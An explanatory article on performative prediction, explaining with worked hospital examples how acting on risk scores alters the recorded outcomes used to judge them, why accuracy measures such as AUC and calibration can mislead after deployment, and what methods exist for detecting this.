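# Measuring the accuracy of AI predictions that change the outcomes they predict

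## How does a prediction change the outcome it is judged by?

A performative prediction is a prediction that influences the outcome it is about, usually because someone acts on it. Weather forecasts don't affect the weather, so an evaluator can grade a year of rain forecasts by checking them against the days on which it rained. By contrast, hospitals, banks, courts, schools, child protection agencies and police forces act on risk scores, which are a model's estimates of the probability that an event such as a death, a default or a new arrest will happen to a person, place or case. They may treat a patient, refuse a loan or send a patrol because of a score. These actions change the event, or at least the record of it, and that record is usually all an evaluator has to check the score against.

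A self-defeating prediction makes its own outcome less likely, as when a warning leads to effective treatment, while a self-fulfilling prediction makes it more likely, as when a poor prognosis leads doctors to withhold treatment. Neither is bad in itself. Zezulka and Genin point out in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* that most people would like predictions of high risk to defeat themselves and predictions of low risk to come true. Problems arise when predictions of high risk fulfil themselves or predictions of low risk defeat themselves.

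### From the score to the record

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) works through the example of a hospital model that warns of septic shock. For each patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the model estimates the probability that blood pressure will fall dangerously low within six hours. A doctor sees a high probability and gives fluids and hydrocortisone at once, and the patient's blood pressure stays normal. The hospital's database now contains a high predicted risk next to a normal blood pressure, so anyone who later grades the model from the database will count a false alarm. The warning may have been false, but a correct warning followed by successful treatment would leave the same entry. Balcarcel and colleagues conclude that the models with the most successful interventions may look the least accurate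 once people use their predictions in real decisions.

A prediction has no effect on the outcome if nobody acts on it, and very little if it prompts a treatment that doesn't work. For this reason, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, urge researchers to treat prediction, decision and outcome as separate steps. When Behncke and colleagues gave randomly chosen employment caseworkers a tool that suggested a programme for each jobseeker, the caseworkers largely ignored it.

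In a second hypothetical example from Balcarcel and colleagues, the prediction is self-fulfilling. A hospital decides not to offer ECMO, a demanding treatment in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body, to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 gives a stem-cell transplant patient with failing lungs a 9% chance, so the patient goes without ECMO and dies. The developers later retrain the model on records from 2020 to 2025, when such patients never received ECMO, and its estimate for the next one drops to 0%. Even if ECMO had become more effective for these patients in the meantime, the records would not show it.

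King and Mertens (2023) write in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* that self-fulfilling predictions "prompt no error signals". If a patient is refused treatment because a model predicts death, and then dies, the prediction looks correct, so the death doesn't prompt anyone to investigate the model as a false alarm would. Modellers may take the death as evidence that the outcome could not have been different.

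### Four ways to disturb the ground truth

A model's ground truth is the set of recorded outcomes that evaluators check it against. In both hospital examples, deploying the model changes the ground truth by changing the outcome itself. Actions other than treatment can also change the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, gives the example of a bank that charges a higher interest rate to an applicant with a high predicted risk of default, which makes the loan harder to repay.

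A prediction can change an outcome just by changing what people expect. In the Oak School experiment, which Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson described in 1968, the researchers told teachers that a test had identified certain children as about to make remarkable intellectual gains. They had picked these children, about a fifth of the school, at random. Eight months later, the children had gained significantly more IQ points than their classmates. Because the selection was random, the prediction itself is the natural explanation, though later reviewers have warned against overstating the size of such effects.

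A decision can also hide the outcome. If a bank refuses an applicant, it can't observe whether the applicant would have repaid the loan, so its repayment records cover only the loans it approved. Statisticians call outcomes "selective labels" when they can be observed only for cases that received a certain decision. A lender with an excellent record on its approved loans may still be wrong about everyone it turned away.

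Crime forecasts can change the records they are judged by. When a police department sends extra officers to a neighbourhood that its software has marked as a hotspot, the officers record more offences. King and Mertens note that this can happen without any change in the background level of crime. The forecast therefore looks accurate in the records whether or not crime rose.

Finally, people can change the information that goes into the model. Loan applicants who know how a scorecard works may open new lines of credit to raise their scores. Fybish and Susnjak imagine a patient who exaggerates symptoms after learning that "high-risk" patients get extra follow-up after discharge. Because the illness hasn't changed, a pattern the model learned from honest answers no longer holds for the exaggerated ones. Sometimes people change the outcome as well. An applicant who pays off old debts to improve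 a score, for example, may become a safer borrower.

A bank can run into several of these problems with a single scorecard, and the evaluator needs to distinguish them because each involves different missing information. A refused applicant has no recorded outcome. A treated patient has one, but it follows a treatment the patient might not have received without the score. Crime figures for a heavily patrolled street are complete, but they partly reflect how closely police watch it.

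### Potential outcomes and three measures of accuracy

For the treated patient, statisticians use the idea of a potential outcome: the outcome a case would have under a stated action, whether or not anyone took that action. Write Y(1) for what happens to a patient with the treatment and Y(0) for what happens without it, each equal to 1 if the bad event occurs and 0 if it does not. Let D be 1 if the patient gets the treatment and 0 otherwise. The outcome in the record is then

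Y = D × Y(1) + (1 − D) × Y(0).

The record shows Y(1) for a treated patient and Y(0) for an untreated one, but never both for the same patient. This makes the sepsis warning hard to judge. When a treated patient does not collapse, the alarm was false if Y(0) was 0, and the treatment prevented a collapse if Y(0) was 1. Nobody can observe which, because the patient was treated. Deployment affects D, whether the patient is treated, so it can change which potential outcome is recorded without changing either outcome.

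An imaginary cohort of 1,000 patients illustrates the usual measures of accuracy. The score gives 200 of them a 40% risk and the other 800 a 5% risk. At first, nobody sees the scores and no patient receives the treatment. Events occur at the predicted rates, with 80 among the 200 and 40 among the 800.

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among all cases with a predicted probability p, the event should occur in a share p of them:

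P(Y = 1 | score = p) = p.

Since 80 out of 200 is 40% and 40 out of 800 is 5%, this score is perfectly calibrated.

The AUC (area under the curve) measures ranking. It is the probability that a random case with the event has a higher score than a random case without it, ties counting half:

AUC = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀),

where s₁ is the score of a case with the event and s₀ the score of a case without it. The cohort has 120 patients with the event and 880 without, which makes 105,600 pairs. In 60,800 pairs the patient with the event has the higher score, and in 40,000 the scores tie, so the AUC is 80,800 / 105,600, or about 0.77. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.

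The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded 0 or 1:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

Lower is better, and the cohort's comes to 0.086.

Calibration, AUC and the Brier score detect different faults. Assigning all 1,000 patients the average risk of 12% keeps the predictions calibrated, but lowers the AUC to 0.5 and worsens the Brier score to 0.106. Halving every original score instead leaves the AUC at 0.77, because the order of the patients doesn't change, but the predictions are no longer calibrated. All three formulas use the recorded outcome Y without correcting for any effect deployment has had on it.

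### Where the idea comes from

Scholars worried about such predictions long before risk scores existed. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts that in 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone, because a forecast with enough authority would set off activity that changed the outcome. The sociologist Merton (1948) named the bias in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* and gave its best-known illustration, a sound bank that fails because depositors hear a rumour that it is failing and rush to withdraw their money. Predictions about Halley's comet, by contrast, do not affect its orbit. Merton also explained that the error lasts because the prophet will cite the course of events as proof of having been right, and he mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", in a footnote. In the usual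 example, already familiar when the philosopher Roger Buck repeated it in 1963, farmers hear that a glut will push down the price of wheat and plant something else, so the glut never arrives. Philosophers still argue over the definition. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, requires somebody to believe the prediction and act on that belief. Machine learning researchers use a looser definition that also covers a lender's software turning down an applicant without anybody believing the prediction.

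In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing on prices, and Herbert Simon, writing on election forecasts, answered Morgenstern's pessimism mathematically. Suppose that publishing a prediction p leads to the outcome R(p), both between 0 and 1. The prediction comes true if p = R(p). On a graph of R(p) against p, the curve starts on or above the diagonal at p = 0 and ends on or below it at p = 1, so if it has no jumps it must meet the diagonal somewhere. At that point a public forecast equals the outcome it causes. This guarantee has limits even in economics. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data. Until 2020, most work in statistics and machine learning still assumed that the model does not affect the data. That year, Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues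 proposed performative prediction, a framework in which the data depend on the model that someone deploys. It has a separate prediction for each person rather than one forecast for a whole economy. It also does not assume that a forecast could be perfect if kept private, so a model that retraining would leave unchanged need not be the best one available.

### What a score can be accurate about

In a second version of the 1,000-patient example, the doctors see the scores and treat all 200 patients at 40%. The treatment halves the risk, so 40 of the 200 have the event instead of 80. The other 800 still have 40 events. Whether the prediction of 40% was wrong depends on whether it was meant as the risk with or without the treatment.

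The 40% prediction may have been of the risk without the score, which is the probability of the event when people decide as usual and nobody sees the score. In that case it was right, as the 80 events in the earlier period confirm. It may have been of the risk under a fixed treatment, which is the probability of the event if everyone received one stated treatment, or none. This risk concerns potential outcomes, and for these patients it has two correct values, 40% untreated and 20% treated. Or the prediction may have been of the risk under deployment, which is the probability of the event when people act on this model's score, in which case it was double the correct value.

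| Group | Risk without the score | Risk if nobody gets the treatment | Risk if everybody gets the treatment | Risk under deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 patients scored at 40% | 40% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| 800 patients scored at 5% | 5% | 5% | 2.5% | 5% |

The table assumes that the treatment would halve the risk of the 800 as well. The Brier score improves after deployment, from 0.086 to 0.078, although the model is no longer calibrated and its AUC has dropped to 0.66. The squared errors shrink because fewer flagged patients have the event, even though the predicted 40% now overstates their risk.

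The risk without the score equals the risk without treatment here only because nobody was getting the treatment beforehand. If doctors had already been treating a third of the 200 patients, chosen more or less at random, a 40% risk under usual care could be the average of a 48% risk for untreated patients and a 24% risk for treated ones. A doctor who took 40% to be the risk without treatment would then underestimate that risk.

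British family doctors use QRISK3, which estimates a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, to help decide who should take statins. Its developers studied people who were not on statins at the start, but did not account for the statins that some patients began taking later. The score is therefore lower than a person's untreated risk. Van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues warn in *Prediction meets causal inference* (2020) that doctors who mistake the score for untreated risk may treat too few people.

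A pneumonia model from the 1990s went wrong in the same way, but more visibly. It was meant to find patients at low risk of death whom a hospital could safely send home, and it rated asthmatics as low risk. Asthmatics with pneumonia had done well because hospitals used to put them straight into intensive care. In the notation above, a hospital needed their Y(0) to decide whether to send them home, but the records contained their Y(1) instead.

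Risk under deployment depends on the users as much as on the model. If doctors act on only half of the warnings, the risk among the 200 is 30% instead of 20%. The same software has a different risk under deployment in a busier hospital, or in the same hospital a year later if its staff no longer trust the alarms.

### Why the value of the decisions is a separate question

These probabilities are not enough for the hospital to decide whether to use the score. Measures of accuracy compare predictions with outcomes, but the hospital has to compare the outcomes of using the score with those of not using it, and then weigh them. In the cohort, deployment prevents 40 events but requires 200 courses of treatment. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the side effects, the cost and what else the staff could have done with their time, none of which accuracy measures include.

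If a treatment had no effect, the flagged patients' risk without the score, risk with or without treatment, and risk under deployment would all be 40%. The prediction would be correct for all of these risks, but useless. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows more generally that, in the settings it studies, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is no use for their decisions, because it has not changed the data.

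An accurate model can also do harm. In a hypothetical example from the same paper, a medical centre wants to cut back on palliative radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer, and decides to keep it for those with the longest predicted survival. The model accurately predicts survival from the tumour's growth rate. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the centre treats the patients who do not benefit and refuses the ones who would, who now die sooner, as predicted. Liu and colleagues observe that deployed systems also sometimes fail to improve health, education or employment even when their models achieve good accuracy on their training data.

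### The dispute over the proper target

Researchers disagree about which of these risks an evaluator should judge a score against, because they have different views of what a prediction is for.

Risk without the score has the most modest defence, which is that it is the easiest to estimate, since ordinary methods and follow-up data suffice, and is sometimes what people want to know. van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, accept it for psychological support and for planning care, and Balcarcel and colleagues allow that a model used purely to estimate risk may need nothing more. The objection is that such a prediction assumes doctors will go on treating patients as they did before, and a doctor who changes a treatment because of the prediction makes that assumption false. Zezulka and Genin add that "This patient is high risk" means "high risk, if you proceed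 as usual", which is of little help to someone deciding how to proceed. Listeners tend to replace it with the more useful "high risk unless you intervene" or "high risk whatever you do", which lead to opposite decisions.

The two groups led by van Geloven, along with Zezulka and Genin, therefore want any score used to choose a treatment to predict the patient's risk under each option. A doctor who sees a risk of 40% without treatment and 20% with it knows what the treatment is likely to achieve, instead of having to guess from the 40% alone. Such predictions also hold up better at other hospitals, because they do not depend on how often doctors at the original hospital prescribed the treatment.

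Zezulka and Genin also make a political argument. They imagine a job centre with too few places on its training courses. Some policymakers want to keep the places for workers at moderate risk of long-term unemployment because they believe training would be wasted on the others, while their opponents want to give priority to those at highest risk. In Swiss administrative data that Zezulka and Genin had analysed earlier, training tended to help high-risk workers more, so the two camps had less reason to disagree than they thought. Ordinary forecasts could not have shown this because they don't include an estimate of training's effect.

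Nobody can observe this target directly, and including treatment among a model's inputs is not enough to make the model predict it. The PREDICT equations for heart disease in New Zealand, developed from the records of more than 400,000 people, are an example. They give a five-year risk of 11% for a certain woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, but 8% for the same woman without the medication. This difference is not evidence that she should stop taking it. Most likely, doctors had prescribed the drug to people with a history of high blood pressure, which raises the risk by itself and which the model left out.

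Randomised trials avoid this confusion, but they tend to be small and include only certain patients, and estimates from ordinary records rely on the strong assumption that no such hidden difference remains. A subtler problem is that telling doctors a patient will do well after admission might make them careless, which would change Y(1) itself. Zezulka and Genin assume that such effects are usually negligible when one person decides on treatment and another gives it, but in an intensive care unit the same person often does both.

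The case for risk under deployment starts with the fact that it measures the outcomes people actually live through. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, holds that the true measure of a model's performance is its performative risk, meaning its average loss on the outcomes that its own deployment produces. Different models produce different outcomes, so comparing two models on one fixed set of records misses part of the difference between them. Risk under deployment also has a practical advantage, because a hospital that has switched the system on can measure it from its own records, as long as no outcomes are missing or distorted.

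Zezulka and Genin reply that a forecaster who aims at this target may leave patients worse off. Suppose doctors treat a share of the 200 patients equal to the published risk p, so that the resulting risk is R(p) = 0.40 − 0.20p. If the published risk is 40%, doctors treat 40% of the group and the resulting risk is 32%, or 64 events, so the forecast looks too high. A forecast of one in three would be exactly right, but it would lead to about three more events than the 40% forecast because fewer patients would be treated. Treating everyone would reduce the total to 40 events.

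Perdomo concedes much of this. The paper proves that there are always predictions that match the outcomes they cause, even where outcomes respond to predictions in jumps, if the predictions may be partly random. It also proves that such predictions can explain none of the variation in outcomes and can even have the highest performative risk of all the models compared. Perdomo proposes rethinking the loss function so that it reflects broader goals than matching outcomes, which makes the value of decisions part of what is called accuracy. Zezulka and Genin object that caseworkers will stop trusting the scores if they discover that someone has adjusted the scores to steer them, and that policymakers may still be arguing about the goals the modeller builds in.

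For a score that prompts treatment, the argument for predicting the risk under each option seems stronger. Doctors cannot choose well between two options from a number that mixes the risks under both, and a forecast that comes true because it led doctors to leave patients untreated is not worth having. But this argument is about what to tell doctors. An evaluator who wants to know how patients fared once the system was running needs the outcomes under deployment, whatever the score was meant to predict. According to van Geloven and colleagues, for many of the clinical models available on websites and in apps, it is unclear how the risk they are meant to predict relates to treatment.

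## What do ordinary accuracy scores show after deployment?

Once doctors act on a model's scores, a change in the AUC does not by itself show whether patients are better or worse off. It can fall because doctors are saving the patients the model flags, or rise because they have stopped treating those patients.

Hospital A, the hospital in the 1,000-patient example, treats nobody before the scores arrive. Its doctors then treat the 200 patients scored at 40%, which halves their risk. Hospital B starts with the same figures but has been treating everyone. When the scores arrive, its managers decide that treatment is wasted on the sickest patients and withdraw it from the 200 scored at 40%, whose risk rises to 60%. The other 800 are still treated, and their risk stays at 5%.

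| | Both hospitals before | Hospital A after | Hospital B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events among the 200 flagged patients | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Events among the other 800 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Total events | 120 | 80 | 160 |
| Patients without the event | 880 | 920 | 840 |
| AUC | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.83 |

Hospital A now has 80 × 920 = 73,600 pairs of one patient with the event and one without it. In 40 × 760 = 30,400 of them, the patient with the event has the higher score. Another 36,800 pairs are ties, 40 × 160 between flagged patients and 40 × 760 between unflagged ones, and each tie counts as half. The AUC is therefore (30,400 + 18,400) / 73,600, or about 0.66.

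Hospital B has 160 × 840 = 134,400 pairs. The patient with the event has the higher score in 120 × 760 = 91,200 of them, and the two scores tie in 120 × 80 + 40 × 760 = 40,000. Counting each tie as half gives (91,200 + 20,000) / 134,400, or about 0.83.

The AUC fell by a tenth at Hospital A, which prevented 40 events, and rose at Hospital B, which caused 40. The AUC depends on how much the two groups differ in risk. Treating the higher-risk group reduces that difference, while withholding care from it increases the difference.

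The model is now miscalibrated at both hospitals. Its prediction of 40% is too high at Hospital A, where 20% of flagged patients have the event, and too low at Hospital B, where 60% do. The usual fix is to recalibrate by replacing 40% with the observed rate. Hospital B's new prediction of 60% would match its records, and the AUC would stay at 0.83. The model would then seem excellent, even though the hospital would still have 40 more events per thousand patients than before it had any model.

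In this example, the Brier score moves the right way only by luck. It improves at Hospital A, as described earlier, and worsens from 0.086 to 0.094 at Hospital B. For a group with predicted risk p and actual event rate r, the average squared error is p² + r(1 − 2p). If p is above one half, 1 − 2p is negative, so preventing events makes the Brier score worse.

### Reading harm or benefit from the AUC

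Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out exactly when a rising AUC accompanies harm. Their model uses one yes-or-no feature, such as whether a tumour is growing fast, and doctors treat a patient if the predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold. The outcome may be bad, like a heart attack, or good, like surviving a year, so the rule covers both hospitals that treat high-risk patients and hospitals that save a scarce treatment for low-risk ones. They assume that doctors treated everyone or no one before the model was introduced and only one of the two groups afterwards, and that the mix of patients stays the same.

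They call a model harmful to a group if the group's outcomes are worse under the new treatment policy than under the old one, and self-fulfilling if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as before. The second definition concerns how well the model ranks patients, whereas in everyday use a self-fulfilling prediction is one that brings about its own outcome.

Under these assumptions, only one group's care changes. The AUC rises if that group's risk moves away from the other group's and falls if it moves closer. An evaluator who knows whose care changed can therefore tell from the change in AUC whether the new care did harm.

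| Whom doctors treat under the model | Whom they treated before | Whose care changes | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | No one | High-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |
| High-risk patients | Everyone | Low-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| Low-risk patients | No one | Low-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| Low-risk patients | Everyone | High-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |

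If a treatment lowers everyone's risk and doctors give it only to high-risk patients, the AUC always falls. Patients' outcomes have improved if no one had the treatment before, but worsened if everyone did, because the low-risk patients have lost it.

None of this depends on how well the model ranked patients beforehand. A hospital can check a model thoroughly on past records, including those from other hospitals, and acting on its predictions may still not help. The bottom row also describes a real practice. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from aggressive treatment that is presumed futile. If the treatment would have helped them, withholding it would lead to earlier deaths, which would make the score look accurate.

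To find out whether such cases occur only under very unusual conditions, the team calculated AUCs before and after deployment for many combinations of baseline risk, treatment effect and feature frequency, using a logistic model and no patient data. They looked mainly at treatments that help on average, because regulators seldom approve others. Harmful models whose AUC rose after deployment occurred across a range of treatment effects, sometimes with an increase of more than 0.1. These cases did not require very strong treatment effects, or effects that differed greatly between the groups.

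The table is less useful when only some patients were treated in the past, as is usually the case. Suppose a hospital had been treating a random half of each group, and now treats all 200 flagged patients and nobody else. Average risk falls among flagged patients and rises among the others, so the two risks move closer and the AUC falls. Without treatment, the risk is 40% for flagged patients and 5% for the others. If treatment halves both risks, the new policy reduces total events from 90 to 80. If treatment halves the lower risk but cuts the higher one only to 36%, the policy increases total events from 106 to 112. The AUC falls in both cases, so the drop doesn't show whether the policy prevented events or added them.

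Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave mixed policies and more complicated features to future work. They recommend the table only for looking back at a model that a hospital deployed without a proper evaluation. They also criticise regulators because, in the guidance they reviewed, the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency asked for monitoring after deployment, but mainly of predictive performance.

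### When a model stays calibrated

The same paper shows that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is no use for treatment decisions. If 40% of the patients scored at 40% have the event both before and after deployment, the event rate in that group has not changed. With one yes-or-no feature, this can happen only if the group's treatment stayed the same, or if it changed and the treatment has no effect on them.

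Part of this result holds beyond the original assumptions, no matter how many features the model uses or how doctors treated people in the past. If the model is calibrated both before and after deployment, and the distribution of its scores is the same, then the number of events must also be the same, so the model can't have reduced the total.

A score can stay calibrated after deployment even if its use changes who has the event. Suppose the score gives each of the 200 flagged patients a 40% risk, which is correct without treatment. Treatment lowers the risk to 20% for 100 of them and raises it to 60% for the other 100. If doctors treat all 200, there are still 80 events and the score is still calibrated, although treatment has helped half the patients and harmed the other half.

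A model can still be useful when the event rate does not change. A hospital might use a score to stop giving an unpleasant drug to patients it does not help. The score would stay calibrated because the drug had no effect on the outcome, and the patients would avoid the side effects. The theorem covers only a model's value for changing the outcome it predicts.

Chance can also make a treatment's effect hard to detect. Among 200 patients with a true risk of 40%, the observed rate can easily be seven percentage points higher or lower. Treatment that cut their risk to 36% would prevent eight events on average, but a model that predicted 40% would probably still pass a calibration check.

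Calibration on past records gives even less protection, because the person reading a prediction has to guess what treatment the patients in those records received. *2-Step Agent* (2026) constructs an example in which a decision-maker correctly believes that a treatment works, then sees a perfectly calibrated prediction. The decision-maker doesn't know how much treatment past patients received, so they wrongly infer that it has little effect and withhold it. The patient does worse than they would have without the prediction. When the decision-maker learns the average past treatment, the same prediction leads to the right choice.

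### Victims of their own success

Medicine has had a name for Hospital A's problem since at least 2019, when Lenert, Matheny and Walsh warned in the title of an article that prognostic models would be "victims of their own success". The septic shock alarm described earlier is an example. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that doctors who see many apparent false alarms may stop trusting the model, and the hospital may switch off a system that was saving lives.

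The same team suggests that hospitals record how often doctors follow a model's advice. If doctors nearly always act on a model's predictions of kidney injury and its accuracy then seems to fall, the reason may be that they are preventing the injuries. This is a useful clue, but the same pattern would appear if doctors were acting on false alarms.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), put numbers on the decay with a simulation based on 130,000 critical-care admissions. They simulated hospitals using models that predict death or acute kidney injury in the first five days of intensive care. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) summarises what happened in three scenarios:

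- When a hospital deployed a model for predicting death and retrained it once on the resulting records, the model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, which is the share of patients without the event whom it correctly leaves unflagged.
- When a hospital deployed a kidney model first and then built a model for predicting death, the second model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity.
- When a hospital deployed both at once, each reduced the effective accuracy of the other by 1% to 28%.

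The last two results matter because hospitals rarely run only one model. When doctors act on a prediction of kidney failure and prevent it, they also change who dies, which can make a separate mortality model less accurate. Vaid calls this a "model-eat-model world" in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* and recommends that health systems track which patients a prediction has affected. The size of these losses in accuracy depends on how the simulated doctors respond and how well their treatments work, so the losses at a real hospital could be much smaller or larger.

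### Is it the model or the world?

Models also go out of date when nobody acts on them. EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, increasingly overestimated risk in records of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011 (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023, *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*). Mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8% while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, yet the AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85. Anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare had improved, and surgeons may have become more willing to operate on risky patients.

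Van Calster's other example involves no feedback. Davis and colleagues built models of kidney injury from the 2003 records of US veterans' hospitals and tested them on admissions up to 2012. The models increasingly overestimated the risk over time, while the AUC stayed around 0.75. Doctors in those years could not have been responding to the predictions, because the team published its work in 2017. Yet after its doctors had used a score successfully, Hospital A also found that the score overestimated risk.

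The pattern of errors is a first clue to whether the model's predictions changed the outcomes. If better nursing had halved everyone's risk at Hospital A, flagged patients would have had a 20% event rate, the same as after treatment. But the unflagged patients' risk would also have fallen, from 5% to 2.5%, and the AUC would have been 0.75 instead of 0.66. Errors that appear only above the threshold at which doctors act are therefore evidence, though not proof, that the predictions changed the outcomes. A new drug for the sickest patients could produce the same figures.

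### Testing with random predictions

A stronger approach is to change the predictions deliberately and see whether the outcomes change. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose such a test for use before anyone trains or deploys a model. For each case, the evaluator tosses a coin to choose a prediction of 0 or 1, and people act on that prediction as they normally would. Once the outcomes are known, the evaluator uses a chi-squared test to check whether the event rates in the two groups differ by more than chance would explain. A significant difference indicates that the predictions affect the outcomes.

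The coin toss is essential because a real model gives high scores to people already at high risk, so their outcomes would differ from other people's even if nobody saw the scores.

The paper also estimates how many cases the test needs. If the event rates in the two groups are a and b, and the test uses the usual 5% significance level, the number per group is

N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²].

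For Hospital A's 200 flagged patients, with a 40% risk untreated and a 20% risk treated, N is about 41. If the test covered the whole cohort, and a prediction of 1 led to treatment that lowered the average risk from 12% to 6%, N would be about 175. For a fall from 12% to 11%, N would be more than 7,800. These figures are too low for planning a study, because N is the size at which an average result only just reaches significance. A study of that size would miss the effect about half the time, and an 80% chance of detecting it requires roughly twice as many cases.

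Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with the cases available. In simulations, ten cases per group were enough when the two rates were very different, but 10,000 were too few when the rates were nearly equal. The test also worked on several standard datasets with artificial effects added, though it needed more cases when one outcome was much more common than the other.

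The researchers found no real dataset collected to study the problem, so they used data from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion website that had shown recommended items in random positions on the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position had a statistically significant effect on clicks in the men's section (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The men's effect was tiny, and only about 0.05% of recommendations led to a click. The test detected the effect in 9% of random samples of 10,000 and 52% of samples of 100,000. In the women's data, it reported an effect in at most about 4% of samples. These results are encouraging, but a position on a page is not a prediction, and a non-significant result does not prove that position had no effect in the women's section.

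The test has two larger weaknesses. It compares averages, so it may miss the effects of predictions that help some people and harm others equally. And in a hospital, it would mean telling doctors that some very sick patients were at low risk. Gower-Winter and Krempl accept that this may be unethical. They add that where effects are too subtle to test for and experiments cannot be run, deploying a model at all may be inappropriate unless some other method can detect those effects.

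### The CheckerBoard method

Predictions can also change which cases turn up later. More borrowers may apply after a lender approves people like them, and fraudsters may repeat a trick that went undetected. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) presents an earlier method for detecting this effect in a data stream (a continuous flow of new cases).

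The evaluator divides the range of one feature, such as income, into bands and predicts 0 for every case in one band and 1 for every case in the next. The predictions swap after a set number of cases, 1,000 in most of the experiments, so a plot of them over time looks like a checkerboard. In each period between swaps, the evaluator compares the first 100 cases with the last 100 to see whether correctly or incorrectly predicted cases have become more common. A statistical test then compares the changes for correct and incorrect predictions across all periods. If cases become more common in the bands that receive a certain prediction, and this growth shifts to the other bands when the predictions swap, an outside trend is unlikely to be the cause.

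In simulations with 100,000 cases each, the method detected strong effects in most runs and did better with longer periods. Gradual outside changes hardly affected it, and sudden ones did so mainly when they happened more often than the predictions were swapped. But when there was no effect, it raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs, although its significance threshold was 1%. Gower-Winter and colleagues call these rates promising. A 20% false alarm rate would be a serious drawback for a hospital or bank deciding whether to withdraw a model.

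They also tried two standard tools for detecting change in data streams. ADWIN, which monitors the incoming data, did better than the CheckerBoard when paired with a model that caused the effect, but it can't distinguish that effect from an outside change. DDM, which detects rises in the model's error rate, failed in every scenario. The simulated predictions were self-fulfilling, which can lower the error rate. An organisation that monitors only its model's errors could therefore miss this kind of feedback.

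The CheckerBoard method has limits. It detected artificial effects almost perfectly in loan and water-quality data, except when the effects were weakest, but it detected nothing in credit-card data where only 0.172% of transactions belonged to the rarer class. It also becomes less sensitive as the deployed model handles more of the cases. Users have to make wrong predictions on purpose, and they have to run the test early, because there is no further change to detect if the model has already pushed the data into a steady state.

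### Monitoring a model whose alerts change treatment

Hospitals that can't issue random predictions can still learn something about a model's accuracy from the patients whom doctors leave untreated. TREWS, a warning system for sepsis, estimates the chance of septic shock under standard care. Its alerts led doctors to order antibiotics sooner, so the outcomes of the patients they treated no longer show whether that estimate was right. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to monitor such a model using only patients who received standard care.

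The AUC for untreated patients would be misleading because most of them have low scores, and the mix of patients changes as doctors come to trust the model more or less. The team instead checks whether untreated patients with a given score still have the event as often as before. In the simplest version, the monitor keeps a running total of each patient's outcome minus their expected risk. An untreated patient with a 40% risk adds 0.6 if the event happens and subtracts 0.4 if it does not. These amounts cancel out on average while the 40% remains correct, but if the true risk rises to 50%, the total grows by an average of 0.1 per patient. The monitor raises an alarm when the total over any recent stretch goes beyond a limit, which the team sets by simulating what chance alone would produce.

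This works under either of two conditions. The first is that, among patients with the same score, the doctor's choice of whom to treat is unrelated to how they would fare untreated. If doctors also use other information, the monitor has to adjust for it. The second allows doctors to use unrecorded information, as long as the resulting difference between untreated patients and all patients stays constant over time. The estimated level of risk would then be wrong, but the monitor would still detect a change in risk.

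An evaluator can separate the model's influence from outside drift by checking the event rate among untreated patients. Suppose doctors treat half of the patients whose predicted risk is 40%, and the event rate in the whole group drops to 30%. If the untreated half still has a rate of 40%, treatment explains the drop. If the untreated half's rate has also fallen to 30%, something else has changed.

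In simulations, Feng and colleagues set the alarm limit to allow a false alarm in 10% of runs. The false alarm rate was above 10% when the monitor started with few patients, and approached 10% as the starting sample grew. The problem was worse when doctors relied heavily on the model. If risk rose mainly among high-risk patients and doctors treated nearly everyone with a score above 50%, the alarm came much later, because the patients whose risk had changed were no longer in the untreated group. In the extreme case, Hospital A treats all 200 flagged patients, so it has no untreated flagged patients on whom to check the 40% figure. The monitor also lost power, by 30% in the worst case, when doctors began to rely more on unrecorded information just as the model started to fail.

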